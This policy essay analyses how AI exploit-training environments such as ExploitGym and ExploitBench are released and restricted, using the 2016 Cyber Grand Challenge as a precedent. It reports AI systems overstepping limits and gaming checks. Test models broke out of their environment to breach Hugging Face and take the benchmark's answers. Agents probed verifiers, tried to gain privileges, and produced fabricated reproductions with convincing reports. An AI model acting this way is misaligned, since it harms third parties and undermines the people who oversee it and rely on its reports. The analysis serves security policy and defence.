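Successful applicants agree to use the benchmark only for lawful testing in controlled environments. They may not redistribute the files, connect the vulnerable services to the public internet or attack other people's systems. They also may not train a model on the benchmark, build a dataset from it or use it to improve an agent. This ban also covers agents' outputs and the records of their attempts, since such records can be used for training too.

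Few people seem to use the gated release. Hugging Face showed five downloads in the previous month, although the low number could be due to the specialised subject as much as to the access restrictions.

People may also be able to bypass the application review. The project's GitHub page, AgentCyberRange, lists a public repository, also called PostExploitBench, where the project only asks people to run agents on isolated targets that they own or have permission to test. If the repository contains the same vulnerable services as the gated dataset, reviewing applicants achieves little, but it is unclear how much the two overlap.

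### Commercial release

Bugcrowd, which bought the maker of Mayhem in 2025, builds reinforcement learning environments that teach the most advanced AI models to find, reproduce, exploit and patch bugs. The company presents these environments as a curriculum for the capabilities that the open benchmark ExploitBench measures.

David Brumley co-wrote both the 2012 paper on Mayhem and the paper on ExploitBench. He lists both Bugcrowd and Carnegie Mellon University as affiliations. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), he described a student who went from beginner to winner of the hacking competition Pwn2Own in two years by working through steadily harder problems. Brumley wants a similar curriculum for AI.

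An open benchmark can help sell private environments because it shows an AI company which skills its model lacks. The company can then buy environments to train the model in those skills.

Another supplier, Turing, sells an environment called CyberBench for training and testing models. Turing advertises 50 tasks, with 30 more each week, in *The security evaluation environment frontier labs actually need*. At that rate, CyberBench would have as many tasks as ExploitGym in about 28 weeks. Each task requires the agent to make a working change to a live system. Turing keeps the tasks difficult enough that leading models, given four attempts, succeed at most 25 per cent of the time, so they still have something to learn.

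Selling an environment keeps it from the general public, but the buyers include companies that train the strongest models. Sellers also have a commercial reason to restrict access, since few customers would pay for tasks that their competitors could download for free. It is unclear whether Bugcrowd or Turing limits what customers do with the agents they train.

### What each project released

An environment has several parts, and its authors can make a different decision about each. The table shows what is known about four projects.

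| Part | ExploitGym | ExploitBench | PostExploitBench | Bugcrowd's environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable build | open, 869 tasks | open, 41 tasks | gated | for customers |
| Triggering input | open | not given to agents | unknown | unknown |
| Reference exploit | none for many tasks, some public elsewhere | not given to agents, some public elsewhere | unknown | unknown |
| Verifier | open | open | gated | unknown |
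| Construction pipeline | described, release of the code unknown | probably open | unknown | unknown |
| Agents' transcripts | one shortened example, the rest unknown | open for publicly available models | unknown | unknown |
| Trained weights | none, tested existing models | none, tested existing models | unknown | unknown |

The vulnerable software is often the least secret part of an environment. Wang and colleagues took everything from public sources, where anyone could find the same old versions. Their release mainly saves other people the work of collecting hundreds of programs, getting them to run and confirming that each flaw is present.

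A triggering input lets an agent skip the first stage of the work. ExploitBench does not supply one, but it does supply the patch, and developers often include a test with a patch to show that the flaw is fixed. Lee and Brumley acknowledge that many of these tests give agents a starting point. They considered removing the tests but kept each patch as its developers had published it. Leaving out one part of an environment therefore achieves less if another part contains much of the same information.

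The verifier took a lot of work, which others can reuse. When Lee and Brumley audited 615 runs of their benchmark, they found 429 submissions that relied on fixed memory addresses, which an agent had guessed or copied from an earlier run. The verifier changes the addresses between rounds, so relying on fixed ones earned no credit. In 19 cases agents tried to inspect the verifier or gain extra privileges, and they failed too. Someone writing a verifier from scratch would have to discover and block such tricks one at a time.

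The construction pipeline deserves more caution than the individual tasks. ExploitBench covers few flaws, which limits its use for training, but Lee and Brumley also wrote a program that takes the identifier of a V8 bug and does most of the packaging automatically. They say all their code is open, which presumably includes this program. Other people could use it to add flaws that Google patched only a week earlier, before many users have updated their browsers. An author who publishes the tasks but keeps the pipeline private releases only a fixed set of mostly ageing flaws.

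Published transcripts can contain working exploits. Lee and Brumley published all their transcripts from publicly available models, about 2,090 if every planned run produced one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, using OpenAI's own agent software, exploited one of the flaws to run code, so the collection presumably includes a working exploit for that flaw. Claude Mythos Preview exploited the same flaw and 17 others in the main test, but its transcripts are probably not in the collection because that model was not public. The transcripts most useful for training an attacker therefore seem to have stayed private.

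Neither open project trained a model, so neither had to decide whether to release weights. An author who does train an agent should decide this separately from whether to release the environment, because anyone with the weights can use the finished agent immediately, without paying for training or getting it to work. The AI Cyber Challenge required teams to release any models they had trained, but its agents earned no points for taking control of software.

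### Patched flaws and the 90-day window

Wang and colleagues included only vulnerabilities that the software's developers had already patched. ExploitBench follows the same rule, and Epoch AI notes that all of its vulnerabilities date from 2024 or later. The rule prevents attackers from using an environment to learn about vulnerabilities that have no patch yet.

The most robust safeguard is including only vulnerabilities that already have patches. Developers can enforce this on their own before release, and it still works after others copy the environment. It also becomes more effective over time as more people install the patches.

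Still, Wang and colleagues go too far when they say that the rule ensures there is no immediate risk to the software ecosystem. The rule concerns patches from the original developers, and a patch doesn't protect the library that still runs last year's booking program. The rule also covers only the flaw that each task is about, while the package contains a whole program that may have others. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview captured 159 flags through flaws other than the intended one. Sometimes an agent dismissed the given flaw as useless and searched for another. Some flaws found this way may still exist in current versions of the software.

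Wang and colleagues promise to follow the usual practice of telling developers first about previously unknown flaws, and to withhold the related material until a patch is available or 90 days have passed. This gives developers time to respond, but after 90 days the team could publish details of a flaw that is still unpatched.

The promise also covers only what the authors find themselves. Someone else who downloads ExploitGym and discovers a new flaw with a stronger model isn't bound by it. They might report the flaw, sell it or use it, and the authors would probably never know. The 90-day window is a sensible rule for a team's own tests, but it offers little protection once other people have the environment.

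### Withheld solutions and sanitised descriptions

Withholding solutions can deny attackers ready-made exploits and keep the test fair by preventing models from learning the answers in advance. Wang and colleagues mention only the second benefit. They didn't have a full set of exploits to withhold, because writing one for every task would have been extremely difficult.

Some solutions to ExploitGym's tasks were already public. Part of its Linux material comes from kernelCTF, a Google programme that collects working exploits and detailed explanations of them. Wang and colleagues removed the exploitation details from the descriptions and reduced each exploit to an input that only triggers the flaw. They also restricted agents' internet access, partly to stop them from cheating by searching the web.

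These steps protect the test much more than the public, because the original exploits are still available from Google. Anyone with a copy of the environment can also put the explanations back, much as CTF-Dojo gave its models contestants' write-ups.

Withholding the solutions protects even less as models improve. GPT-6 Astra can exploit every flaw in ExploitBench, so withholding them would now make little difference to somebody who could use such a model without its safeguards. It would still hinder people who have only weaker models.

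Solution files can also leak even if their owner never chose to release them. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that models under test in July went to "extreme lengths" to obtain the solution to ExploitGym. Huang writes that the models took the answers from Hugging Face's production database. Many tasks have no reference exploit, so it is unclear what those answers contained.

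The breach does not seem to have changed how ExploitGym is released. The day after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Huang told readers they could run the benchmark on their own models that week. Wang and colleagues' page for the conference version of the paper links to the code on GitHub.

### Requests not to train

In their instructions for ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley advise users against reinforcement learning on the benchmark. In their paper, however, they count the design's suitability for training as an advantage. They even recommend that trainers leave out the reminders the test software can send an agent, since a model might come to depend on them.

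The two positions are compatible if the advice is meant only to keep these 41 flaws useful as a test. On that reading, Lee and Brumley don't object to people training models on other flaws in environments of this design. The advice would then not limit the spread of exploitation skills, so it would not be a safeguard against misuse.

The advice not to train on the benchmark would be hard to enforce. A model's much lower score on new flaws than on public ones could suggest that its developer ignored the advice, but it could also have other causes. GPT-6 Astra's lower score on newer flaws therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI trained it on the benchmark.

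ExploitGym's licence goes further and permits training. Wang and colleagues describe the benchmark as strictly for research and evaluation, but its Apache 2.0 licence does not restrict what people use the code for. An AI company could use the code to train a model to write exploits without breaking the licence, although this would go against the benchmark's stated purpose.

PostExploitBench's ban is the strongest of these measures because applicants have to accept it before they get the files. OpenCyberRange can reject applicants it distrusts, and it knows which accounts it has approved. It might also be able to take legal action against someone who broke the agreement, but it would first have to discover the breach. That would be hard because companies rarely reveal everything they use in training, and a model's skills don't show where it learned them.

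The ban on redistribution has a similar weakness. If an approved user passes the files to a friend, the user has broken the agreement, but the friend never signed it. OpenCyberRange could refuse the user future releases, but it could not get the files back from the friend or from anyone the friend had sent them to.

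## Whether the Cyber Grand Challenge is a sound precedent

Anyone can download ExploitGym and ExploitBench, and the Cyber Grand Challenge could be cited for or against releasing them this way. A critic who thinks it reckless could point out that in 2016 DARPA kept seven much weaker systems on an isolated network, with referees watching. A supporter could point to the archive that DARPA opened afterwards.

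### Two arguments from one contest

Nobody seems to have published the critic's case as a complete argument. A reconstruction needs four premises:

- Premise 1: DARPA restricted the contest in order to limit misuse.
- Premise 2: The restrictions did limit misuse.
- Premise 3: Today's executable vulnerability environments resemble the contest in the respects that matter.
- Premise 4: If restrictions limited misuse in one case, similar restrictions should apply to anything that resembles it in those respects.
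- Conclusion: Authors of today's environments should restrict them in similar ways.

The supporter argues that DARPA published the flawed programs after the final, along with working attacks and patches, and no known harm followed. Today's environments resemble those programs, the argument goes, so they should be released openly too. MIT Lincoln Laboratory describes the contest's isolated network on the same page where it offers the archive freely. Mike Walker, who ran the contest for DARPA, also hoped for openness. In remarks that the Department of Defense published the week of the final, he predicted an "open-technology revolution" in software defence that would benefit the military as well as everyone else.

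If today's environments are more dangerous than the 2016 programs, that undermines the supporter's argument, because releasing something harmless is a poor guide to releasing something harmful. The difference might even help the critic, who could argue that if DARPA thought weak systems and invented software needed an air gap, stronger agents and real software need at least as much isolation. But this argument works only if DARPA created the air gap because it feared misuse.

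### Fair play or safety

In its FAQ, DARPA described four attacks that it had designed the qualifying event's scoring to prevent. In one, a team would submit thousands of proofs of a single flaw and claim credit for each. In the other three, a team would secretly register fake teams, which would leave hidden weaknesses for the real team to exploit, submit only attacks that the real team had already patched against, or mark their attacks so that the real team could recognise and block them. All four are ways of cheating, and none would harm anybody outside the contest. But DARPA published only part of this analysis, and may have considered misuse in the rest.

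Other organisers gave similar reasons. Price and colleagues wanted the scoring to be fair, resistant to collusion, relevant to the real world and fully automatic. They were unlikely to discuss containment in a paper about scoring, though they do mention that the organisers needed a "distinct and protected arena". Thompson and Vidas explain that they vetted the software competitors submitted because up to $6.75 million in prizes was at stake. The government wanted to be confident that the winners had earned their money, and competitors deserved evidence that everyone had obeyed the rules.

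DARPA also showed little concern about who might learn from the contest. It rejected a suggestion to break ties in the qualifying event by submission time because this could penalise international competitors with slow connections or inconvenient time zones. An agency that wanted to keep these skills inside the United States would have had little reason to worry about that. DARPA did exclude people on a US sanctions list and forbid illegal activity "for the purpose of participation", but almost any government contest would do the same. It also kept the teams' technical papers private, but the risk it addressed was that contractors might copy or commercialise a team's ideas.

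The best evidence for a safety motive is that DARPA presented DECREE, the contest's special operating system, as a safe environment for research, both at its release and in the FAQ. So safety was probably one aim of at least one decision. But that decision was about how the software was designed, and DARPA let anyone have it from the first day. DARPA also left some settings adjustable to help researchers adapt DECREE to other processors and design their own contests. Making software fairly harmless and then releasing it to everyone is close to the opposite of what the critic recommends.

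The critic can reply that DARPA's motives don't matter, because an air gap meant to prevent cheating would also have stopped a stray attack. This is a good reply, but a critic who makes it can no longer claim that DARPA's experts judged the restrictions necessary for safety, and has to show that the restrictions prevented some harm.

### Whether the restrictions prevented any harm

No known harm came from the final, but the restrictions can explain this only if harm was likely without them. DARPA's own view of the systems suggests that it wasn't. A year into the contest, Walker predicted in *Machine vs. Machine* that the first systems would be unable to compete meaningfully with experts or defend working networks. After the final, he told the audience that the systems ran only on a very simple research operating system and used a huge amount of computing power to examine small example programs.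 He called the bugs they had found impressive but less complex than real ones. He compared the systems to Stanley, the self-driving car that won a DARPA race in 2005 but could not handle traffic.

A rough calculation shows how little we can learn from one harmless event with weak systems. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that the restrictions worked perfectly and that they did nothing. Suppose also that unrestricted systems had a 2 per cent chance of causing harm. A harmless final was then 98 per cent likely even if the restrictions did nothing, so observing one should raise our confidence in the restrictions only from 50 per cent to 1/(1 + 0.98), or about 50.5 per cent. If the chance of harm was 80 per cent, our confidence should rise to 1/(1 + 0.2), or about 83 per cent. Both chances of harm are invented, but anyone who accepts Walker's description should choose one near 2 per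 cent.

The supporter's argument has the same weakness. The contest's programs have been public for years without any known harm, but nobody uses the programs, so exploits for them could hardly have done much.

The restrictions were also too narrow to hold back automated exploitation in general. Brumley (2018) describes research outside the contest that found 13,875 new bugs in other programs and produced 250 exploits that would let an attacker run commands. Brumley contrasts the $21 cost of each exploit with the $145,000 a hacker earned for three. The competing systems did not stay confined after the final either. Booher (2017) reports in *Understanding and Securing DoD Weapon Systems* that by February 2017, DARPA, US Cyber Command, the Air Force and the Navy were investing in the contest's tools to protect military systems.

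Still, isolation during the final was sensible, because the machines did things the organisers had not planned. Besides the unintended exploits that Thompson counted, Price and colleagues report that one system's attacks kept the victim's processor busy after they had scored, which could slow the victim's other programs. After the qualifying event, a team complained to DARPA that some rivals' patched programs disrupted the software it used to analyse them. DARPA declined to add any protection for the final.

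None of this threatened the public, but an organiser who cannot predict what machines will do has a good reason to keep them on a closed network while they run. That unpredictability does not justify limiting who may have the programs afterwards.

### Invented targets and real ones

The most obvious difference between the contest and many of today's environments is the software. An exploit for the contest's mail server does not work on any software that people use, whereas an exploit for one of ExploitBench's browser flaws might work, after some adaptation, on every copy of the browser that users have not updated.

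The critic and the supporter both rely on the comparison, and either could reply that an agent's skill matters more than individual exploits. An agent practises to get better at exploiting software it has not seen, and some of what it learns from invented programs should carry over to real ones, since DARPA chose types of flaw that are common in real software. On this view, the contest and today's environments differ only in degree.

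This answer works well for CTF-Dojo, whose puzzles mostly come from contests, but it covers only one of the two risks from ExploitGym and ExploitBench. An agent that practises on them may become better at exploitation in general, and it also produces exploits for particular programs that people use.

### A referee that the user can rewrite

In 2016 DARPA ran the referee on its own machines, so teams could object to the scoring but not change it. This control let DARPA reward attack and repair together. In the qualifying event, a system that attacked programs without repairing any scored 0.

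Suppose a developer builds an environment from the library's booking program and copies that rule. An agent breaks into the program but does not repair it. Availability is 1, security is 0 and evaluation is 2, so the score is 1 × 0 × 2 = 0, and training does not favour the attack. Someone who downloads the environment to train an attacking agent can delete the security factor. The same attempt then scores 1 × 2 = 2, while an agent that does nothing scores 1, so training favours the attack. The change might take one line of code. Joint scoring therefore constrains an agent only while the organiser runs the referee.

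Users also change the scoring for ordinary reasons. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's own grader for ExploitGym did not check whether an agent had used the intended flaw, although the published grader does. An environment's author therefore cannot assume that even a reputable laboratory will train or test agents under the published rules.

DARPA withheld its measuring code from teams that might use it to trick the scoring system. It knew of no technology that could guarantee the integrity of code while an adversary examined it. The problem is worse for downloadable environments, because anyone who downloads one controls its scoring code and can change the results directly.

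An author could have some of the control DARPA had by keeping the verifier on a server, having users submit their agents' attempts, and refusing anyone who seemed to be training an attacker. But the server would cost money for as long as people used the environment, and a user who had the vulnerable software could write a cruder verifier of their own. DARPA's control also achieved less in the final, where a system could earn full marks without repairing anything.

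### Isolation that depends on each user

DARPA could isolate the final because it ran the machines, but each user of a published environment decides whether to keep it off the internet. Isolation can also fail even when the user wants it. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on ExploitGym left their test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems.

The breach strongly supports better isolation wherever agents run. It gives authors little reason to restrict release to people they have vetted, because almost any vetting process would have approved OpenAI, which had a legitimate reason to test its models.

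Some people drew the opposite lesson. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Axios that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" and called for every defender to have broad access to AI. Willison (2026), a software blogger, thought the incident showed how unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. But both were talking about access to models, and defenders can have strong models without every attacker having a ready-made environment for training one.

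The contrast with 2016 is also limited, because DARPA isolated only the final. For two years before that, people could download practice programs and run them anywhere, and the qualifying event took place over the internet. DARPA, too, left isolation to the users of its software. The risk was small because an attack that escaped from someone's laptop would have reached almost no other computers running DECREE programs.

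Turning off the network by default is still worthwhile because it helps users avoid accidents, but it can't stop someone who intends to attack other people's computers.

### One event and unlimited copies

DARPA reserved the right to change or cancel the contest at any time. If a system had behaved dangerously during the final, the organisers could have stopped the event. An author who discovers a problem with a published environment can take down the official copy, but other people's copies will keep working.

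People can also run those copies with models built after the environment's release. A risk assessment of ExploitBench based on the models available in May 2026, when it was released, would have been outdated by September, when a new model got a perfect score.

Supporters can fairly reply that an environment should be compared with the programs DARPA published, which anyone can also copy forever, rather than with the event. This is probably the strongest point in favour of the open archive as a precedent. But DARPA could safely give up control of its programs because better agents would not make them worth attacking. Publishing real flaws is equally safe only when hardly any vulnerable copies of the software are left.

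### What it would mean to copy DARPA

An author who followed DARPA's example would keep the tasks secret until the test was over, run the test on isolated machines, and then publish nearly everything, including working attacks and patches. So even if today's environments closely resembled the contest, the precedent would not justify restricting access to them permanently.

DARPA's limits on the programs were temporary and disadvantaged outsiders little. PostExploitBench's gate has no planned end, and it excludes people for as long as it lasts. Such a gate may be justified, but the justification has to come from what people could do with the environment, not from the contest.

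### Three hard cases

Someone could repackage the 2016 programs as a training environment for today's code agents. Much of the work is already done, because *cb-multios* offers versions for ordinary operating systems, along with functionality tests, triggering inputs, patches and tools for measuring performance. The critic's argument should apply here if it applies anywhere, because the software is the same as in the contest. Yet restricting access to that environment would be almost useless, because anyone can still get the programs elsewhere. Trail of Bits noted before the final that DARPA had already released the source code of more than 100 of them.

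The critic could fairly object that DARPA could not have known in 2016 that language models would one day practise on its programs thousands of times, so its decision to publish doesn't settle the question by itself. But the exploits the models produced would be useless against software that people rely on. The agents might acquire some general skill, as the models trained on CTF-Dojo's puzzles did, although that improvement was demonstrated only on other puzzles. The strongest agents probably have little left to learn from small programs that have been public for years. Releasing the new package therefore seems reasonable.

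DARPA's open archive is a good precedent for an environment of real flaws that have been patched everywhere. If the library's booking program had only ever run on the supplier's own servers, one update would have protected every library at once. The flaw once exposed real addresses, but an exploit for it would now be as useless as one for the contest's mail server. Whether the software is real or invented therefore matters less than whether anyone still runs a vulnerable copy.

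It is hard to be sure that no vulnerable copy remains. A former employee may have set one up for another customer, or a different company may have reused the code without noticing the mistake. An author can reduce this doubt by choosing software that only its supplier has ever run. That would exclude most of the open-source projects in CyberGym and ExploitGym, since anyone can download and keep old versions. Real code may also teach agents more than small invented programs do, so the environment would still carry somewhat more risk than the 2016 programs.

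The hardest case is an environment built from real flaws in devices that people rarely update. Suppose a library's front door has an electronic lock, and the manufacturer issued a patch for it last year. Installing the patch requires a visit from a technician, and few libraries have arranged one. An environment built from this flaw would satisfy the rule that Wang and colleagues follow for ExploitGym, because the manufacturer has patched the flaw. But an agent could learn from it to write an exploit that opens library doors for the next ten years. Delaying publication by 90 days would make little difference, since most of the locks would still be vulnerable afterward.

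DARPA released nothing like this environment, so its open archive doesn't support publishing it. Its restrictions provide little support for withholding it, because they mostly kept a contest fair. DARPA's choice of software is a more helpful precedent. One of its sample programs recreated an old Windows flaw in a form that posed no threat to Windows. The author could similarly write and publish an invented program with the same kind of mistake as the lock, and share the real lock's software only with the manufacturer and researchers who are helping to protect it.

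The invented program would be a worse test than the real one because it would leave out the peculiarities of real locks, which researchers need to study. But releasing a more realistic version would put libraries at risk, and most of them would have no say in the decision. Researchers would have a stronger objection if they pointed out that attackers can already study the manufacturer's patch and build an environment themselves. The harder that is, the more withholding the real environment would protect the libraries.

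## Whether withholding an environment would hinder attackers more than defenders

Attackers who wanted their own environment for the library lock could work from the manufacturer's patch, descriptions of the flaw in public databases, and the lock itself, which anyone can buy. If an AI agent can assemble a working environment from these, keeping the original private won't stop attackers but will inconvenience honest researchers.

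Researchers have tested parts of this argument on device software, web applications and contest puzzles.

### How often agents can rebuild an environment

*ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of withholding an environment. For each of 30 known vulnerabilities in routers, cameras and similar devices, it gave AI agents only the flaw's number in the public catalogue. An agent had to find out what the flaw was, obtain the device's built-in software, run it on an ordinary computer and trigger the flaw. Five models tried each flaw three times, for 450 runs in total.

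Only 16 runs succeeded, and they covered 5 of the 30 flaws. GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, reproduced all five. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and a DeepSeek model reproduced one each, and a Xiaomi model reproduced none.

In 204 runs, or 45 per cent, the agent wrote an imitation of the device's software and attacked that instead. Many of these imitations came with genuine crashes and convincing reports. Training a model on them would teach it to attack programs the agent had made up, with flaws the agent had put there.

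Many runs failed because the agent gave up early. In 14 of 15 runs on one router flaw, the agent assumed the software was unavailable. In the remaining run, the agent looked and found the manufacturer offered it for download. He and colleagues think GLM-5.2 did best because it persisted, and newer models may well persist longer. Device software is also unusually hard to rebuild, because it needs particular hardware and its source code is usually secret. We can therefore learn more from these results about the lock than about the open-source programs in ExploitGym.

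Agents did somewhat better with web applications. In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested three agent programs, each with three models, on 80 known flaws and supplied the source code of the vulnerable version. The agents succeeded in 20 to 39 per cent of cases when they only had to get the application running. When they also had to find the flaw and prove it, the best combination of program and model succeeded on 10 per cent of the flaws at the first attempt and 22.5 per cent within three attempts.

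That combination reproduced 63 per cent of one type of flaw in code libraries, which need little setup. It reproduced none of the flaws that let an attacker tamper with database queries, partly because the agents struggled to set up applications that depend on a database.

Successful reproductions cost about $2 and took about half an hour on average, not counting failed attempts. Nine attempts failed for every one that succeeded, so the total cost per success was about $22 if a failure cost as much as a success, and about $47 if every failure used up the $5 limit.

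The models in that study are now well over a year old, so current ones would probably do much better. But Liu and colleagues left out projects larger than 30 megabytes, which excludes many of the programs attackers care about most.

The automatic builder in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* had a far higher success rate, producing working packages for the same 650 of 658 contest puzzles (98.8 per cent) in each of three runs. But the public archive already held each puzzle's files and brief notes on how to reproduce it, so the builder never had to track down old software or work out what was wrong with it. The automatic check also required only that the package start and any network service in it respond, so a package could pass even if its puzzle was impossible to solve. The researchers tried out a tenth of the packages by hand.

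This shows that packaging takes almost no effort once someone has collected the parts. An author who publishes the vulnerable software with instructions and withholds only the finished package therefore withholds very little. The result is much weaker evidence about real software, because the agents in *ReproBench* mostly failed at finding the software and getting it to run.

With the agents in these studies, a patient person could therefore rebuild some environments, but not everyone could rebuild whichever one they wanted. This is probably becoming possible for more people. In December 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that the progress of leading models changes the risks for every organisation.

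### What rebuilding costs

The cost of rebuilding withheld environments may deter even people who are able to do it. If rebuilding one environment costs c, anyone who needs n of them and lacks the originals, whether attacker or defender, has to pay about c × n or go without.

*ReproBench* gives a rough estimate of c. The recorded model fees came to $329, or about $66 for each of the five flaws that agents reproduced. Using only GLM-5.2 would have cost about $29 per flaw.

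Checking the results would have cost more than the fees. The agents produced 16 real reproductions and 204 imitations, so a trainer would have had to examine 44 results for every flaw. At an invented price of $20 per check, that would add $880 and bring c to roughly $950. He and colleagues automated the checking with a language model, but the model relied on a file of public evidence about each flaw, and they had chosen flaws with plenty of such evidence.

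A more honest and persistent model would reduce both costs. The table compares c = $1,000, close to the estimate above, with c = $20, which better agents might achieve. All amounts are illustrative.

| Purpose | n | Total if c = $20 | Total if c = $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying one flaw | 1 | $20 | $1,000 |
| A benchmark the size of ExploitBench | 41 | $820 | $41,000 |
| A large training collection | 1,000 | $20,000 | $1 million |

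Withholding a large collection of environments would seriously hinder most people if each cost $1,000 to build, but if each cost $20, it would hardly hinder anyone who can afford to train a capable model.

The agents may be unable to reproduce some flaws however often they try, so money is not the only limit. He and colleagues chose their 30 flaws from 696 candidates, and the agents reproduced one in six. At that rate, all 696 would yield only about 116 environments.

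The same costs don't hinder attackers and defenders equally. A criminal who uses an existing model to break into one unpatched system needs no training environments, so n is 0. A government's hackers may need thousands and can pay for them. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the most advanced AI-enabled operations will probably remain with highly capable states, which have the money, data and expertise to adapt models or build their own.

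Withholding mostly affects people between these extremes, who would train or test a model if the environments were free but cannot or will not pay to rebuild them. This group includes university researchers, small security firms and some criminal gangs. A gang may see $41,000 as a good investment because it keeps what it steals, but a researcher's work mostly benefits other people, and $41,000 may be more than their whole budget. When rebuilding costs a moderate amount, complete secrecy could therefore hinder defenders more than attackers.

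If approved defenders are given copies, however, they only have to apply, while attackers still have to pay c × n to rebuild the environments. On this calculation, gated access is better than complete secrecy as long as it keeps attackers out and lets most defenders in. It becomes less useful as c falls, because attackers can then rebuild the environments more cheaply.

Withholding an environment achieves little if people can get something similar elsewhere. ExploitGym and ExploitBench are already public, so an attacker who wants to practice on browser flaws would lose little if a third collection stayed private. Attackers would lose more if environments for door locks were withheld, because neither public collection contains anything like them.

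### What defenders gain from open environments

Open environments let outsiders check what AI companies report about their own models, and let people test defences. When Wang and colleagues turned on mitigations and repeated the tasks that Claude Mythos Preview had solved, the model failed on 77 per cent of the ordinary programs and 75 per cent of the Linux tasks, but only 55 per cent of the browser-engine tasks. Although there were only 12 Linux tasks, the comparison gives browser developers a reason to examine their mitigations more closely, and with the environment they can repeat the test after each improvement.

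Open environments could also improve repair tools. Automatic checks in the AI Cyber Challenge let through patches that human reviewers later rejected. With an environment that rewards working exploits, developers can test a patch harder by applying it and checking whether a capable agent can still break in. Such tests are becoming more valuable as the number of patches grows. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Few projects have enough people to examine that many patches closely.

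Researchers outside the large AI companies probably gain the most from released environments, because otherwise they often have to build their own. Liu and colleagues, who work at two Chinese universities, built environments for all 80 of their web flaws by hand. They note that reproducing a single vulnerability manually often takes days or weeks. They put their study's material online, which spares the next group some of that work.

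Open environments may produce better patches, but they do little to get those patches installed. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) describes a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A hospital, for example, can't let an agent patch its computers without making sure they will still work afterwards, while an attacker doesn't have to worry about that.

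### What attackers gain

Attackers gain most if someone uses the environments to improve an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a company's filters.

In May 2026, GLM-5.1, a downloadable model, was far behind the best hosted models on ExploitGym. The training gains on CTF-Dojo suggest that practice can narrow that gap, although those gains were on capture-the-flag puzzles. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* acknowledges in its ethics statement that the approach lowers the technical barrier to training powerful agents.

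If one developer pays for the environments and training and then publishes the weights, many attackers can use the improved model for free. The developer need not intend any harm, and may work for a company that wants its coding model to be good at finding bugs. The cost of rebuilding environments therefore matters less for the typical attacker than for the few organisations that train open models, some of which could easily afford it.

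Attackers already use open models. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, a report for the news site CyberScoop, describes what the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined software designed for authorised security testing with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC found nothing novel in the vulnerabilities or the attacks, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, it also said that the tools gave attackers "no new capability".

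One case shows how little skill an attacker may now need. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target to an agent and asked it for a way in, without explaining how to look for one. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

Withholding environments would probably have prevented few of these attacks, because existing models could already exploit old weaknesses that nobody had fixed. The flaw in the Argentine case also involved database queries, while ExploitGym and ExploitBench mostly cover errors in how programs handle memory.

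However, the absence of novel attacks is not very reassuring about environments built from N-day vulnerabilities, because they teach agents to exploit known flaws, and these attackers were looking for known flaws in neglected systems. The NCSC's findings also suggest that attackers would quickly adopt a better open model, and that they readily reuse tools made for defenders.

### Restricting the model instead

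AI companies can also limit who uses a model for this kind of work. OpenAI does this through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, and Anthropic through its Cyber Verification Program. Wang and colleagues used both programmes to run their main experiments without the companies' filters.

Approval doesn't remove every safeguard. A model may still refuse because its developer trained it to, and GPT-5.4 refused 36 times during the ExploitGym tests. Companies can also restrict access to a whole model. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) notes that Anthropic has restricted access to its Mythos models since April 2026. Anthropic's Fable models are more likely to refuse to turn a flaw into an exploit.

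When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default filters on, the filters stopped every attempt, mostly before the first action. In the other cases, the model made an average of 4.4 requests and never got beyond gathering information about the target. But the test covered only one model with standard instructions, and nobody tried to disguise their aim. It shows that filters can stop someone who asks openly for an exploit, but it is weaker evidence that they would stop a determined attacker.

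A filter has two advantages over a restricted environment. It applies whenever someone uses the model, whatever software they are attacking, so it can protect programs that no one has packaged into an environment. The company can also tighten the filter or withdraw a user's approval later, whereas an author can't control copies of an environment once they are published.

Filters cover only models that a company hosts, and attackers can get access even to some of those through the illegal resellers described in the NCSC's report. Restricting an environment has no effect on models that can already write exploits, but it can slow the training of open-weight models.

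Restricting models also hinders defenders. After the breach of July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. They had to submit large amounts of real attack code, and the requests were blocked by the models' filters, which could not distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker". The staff switched to GLM-5.2, the kind of unfiltered open model that also helps attackers, and ran it on their own computers. A vetted-access programme could have let them use the stronger commercial models, but probably only if Hugging Face had obtained approval before the attack began.
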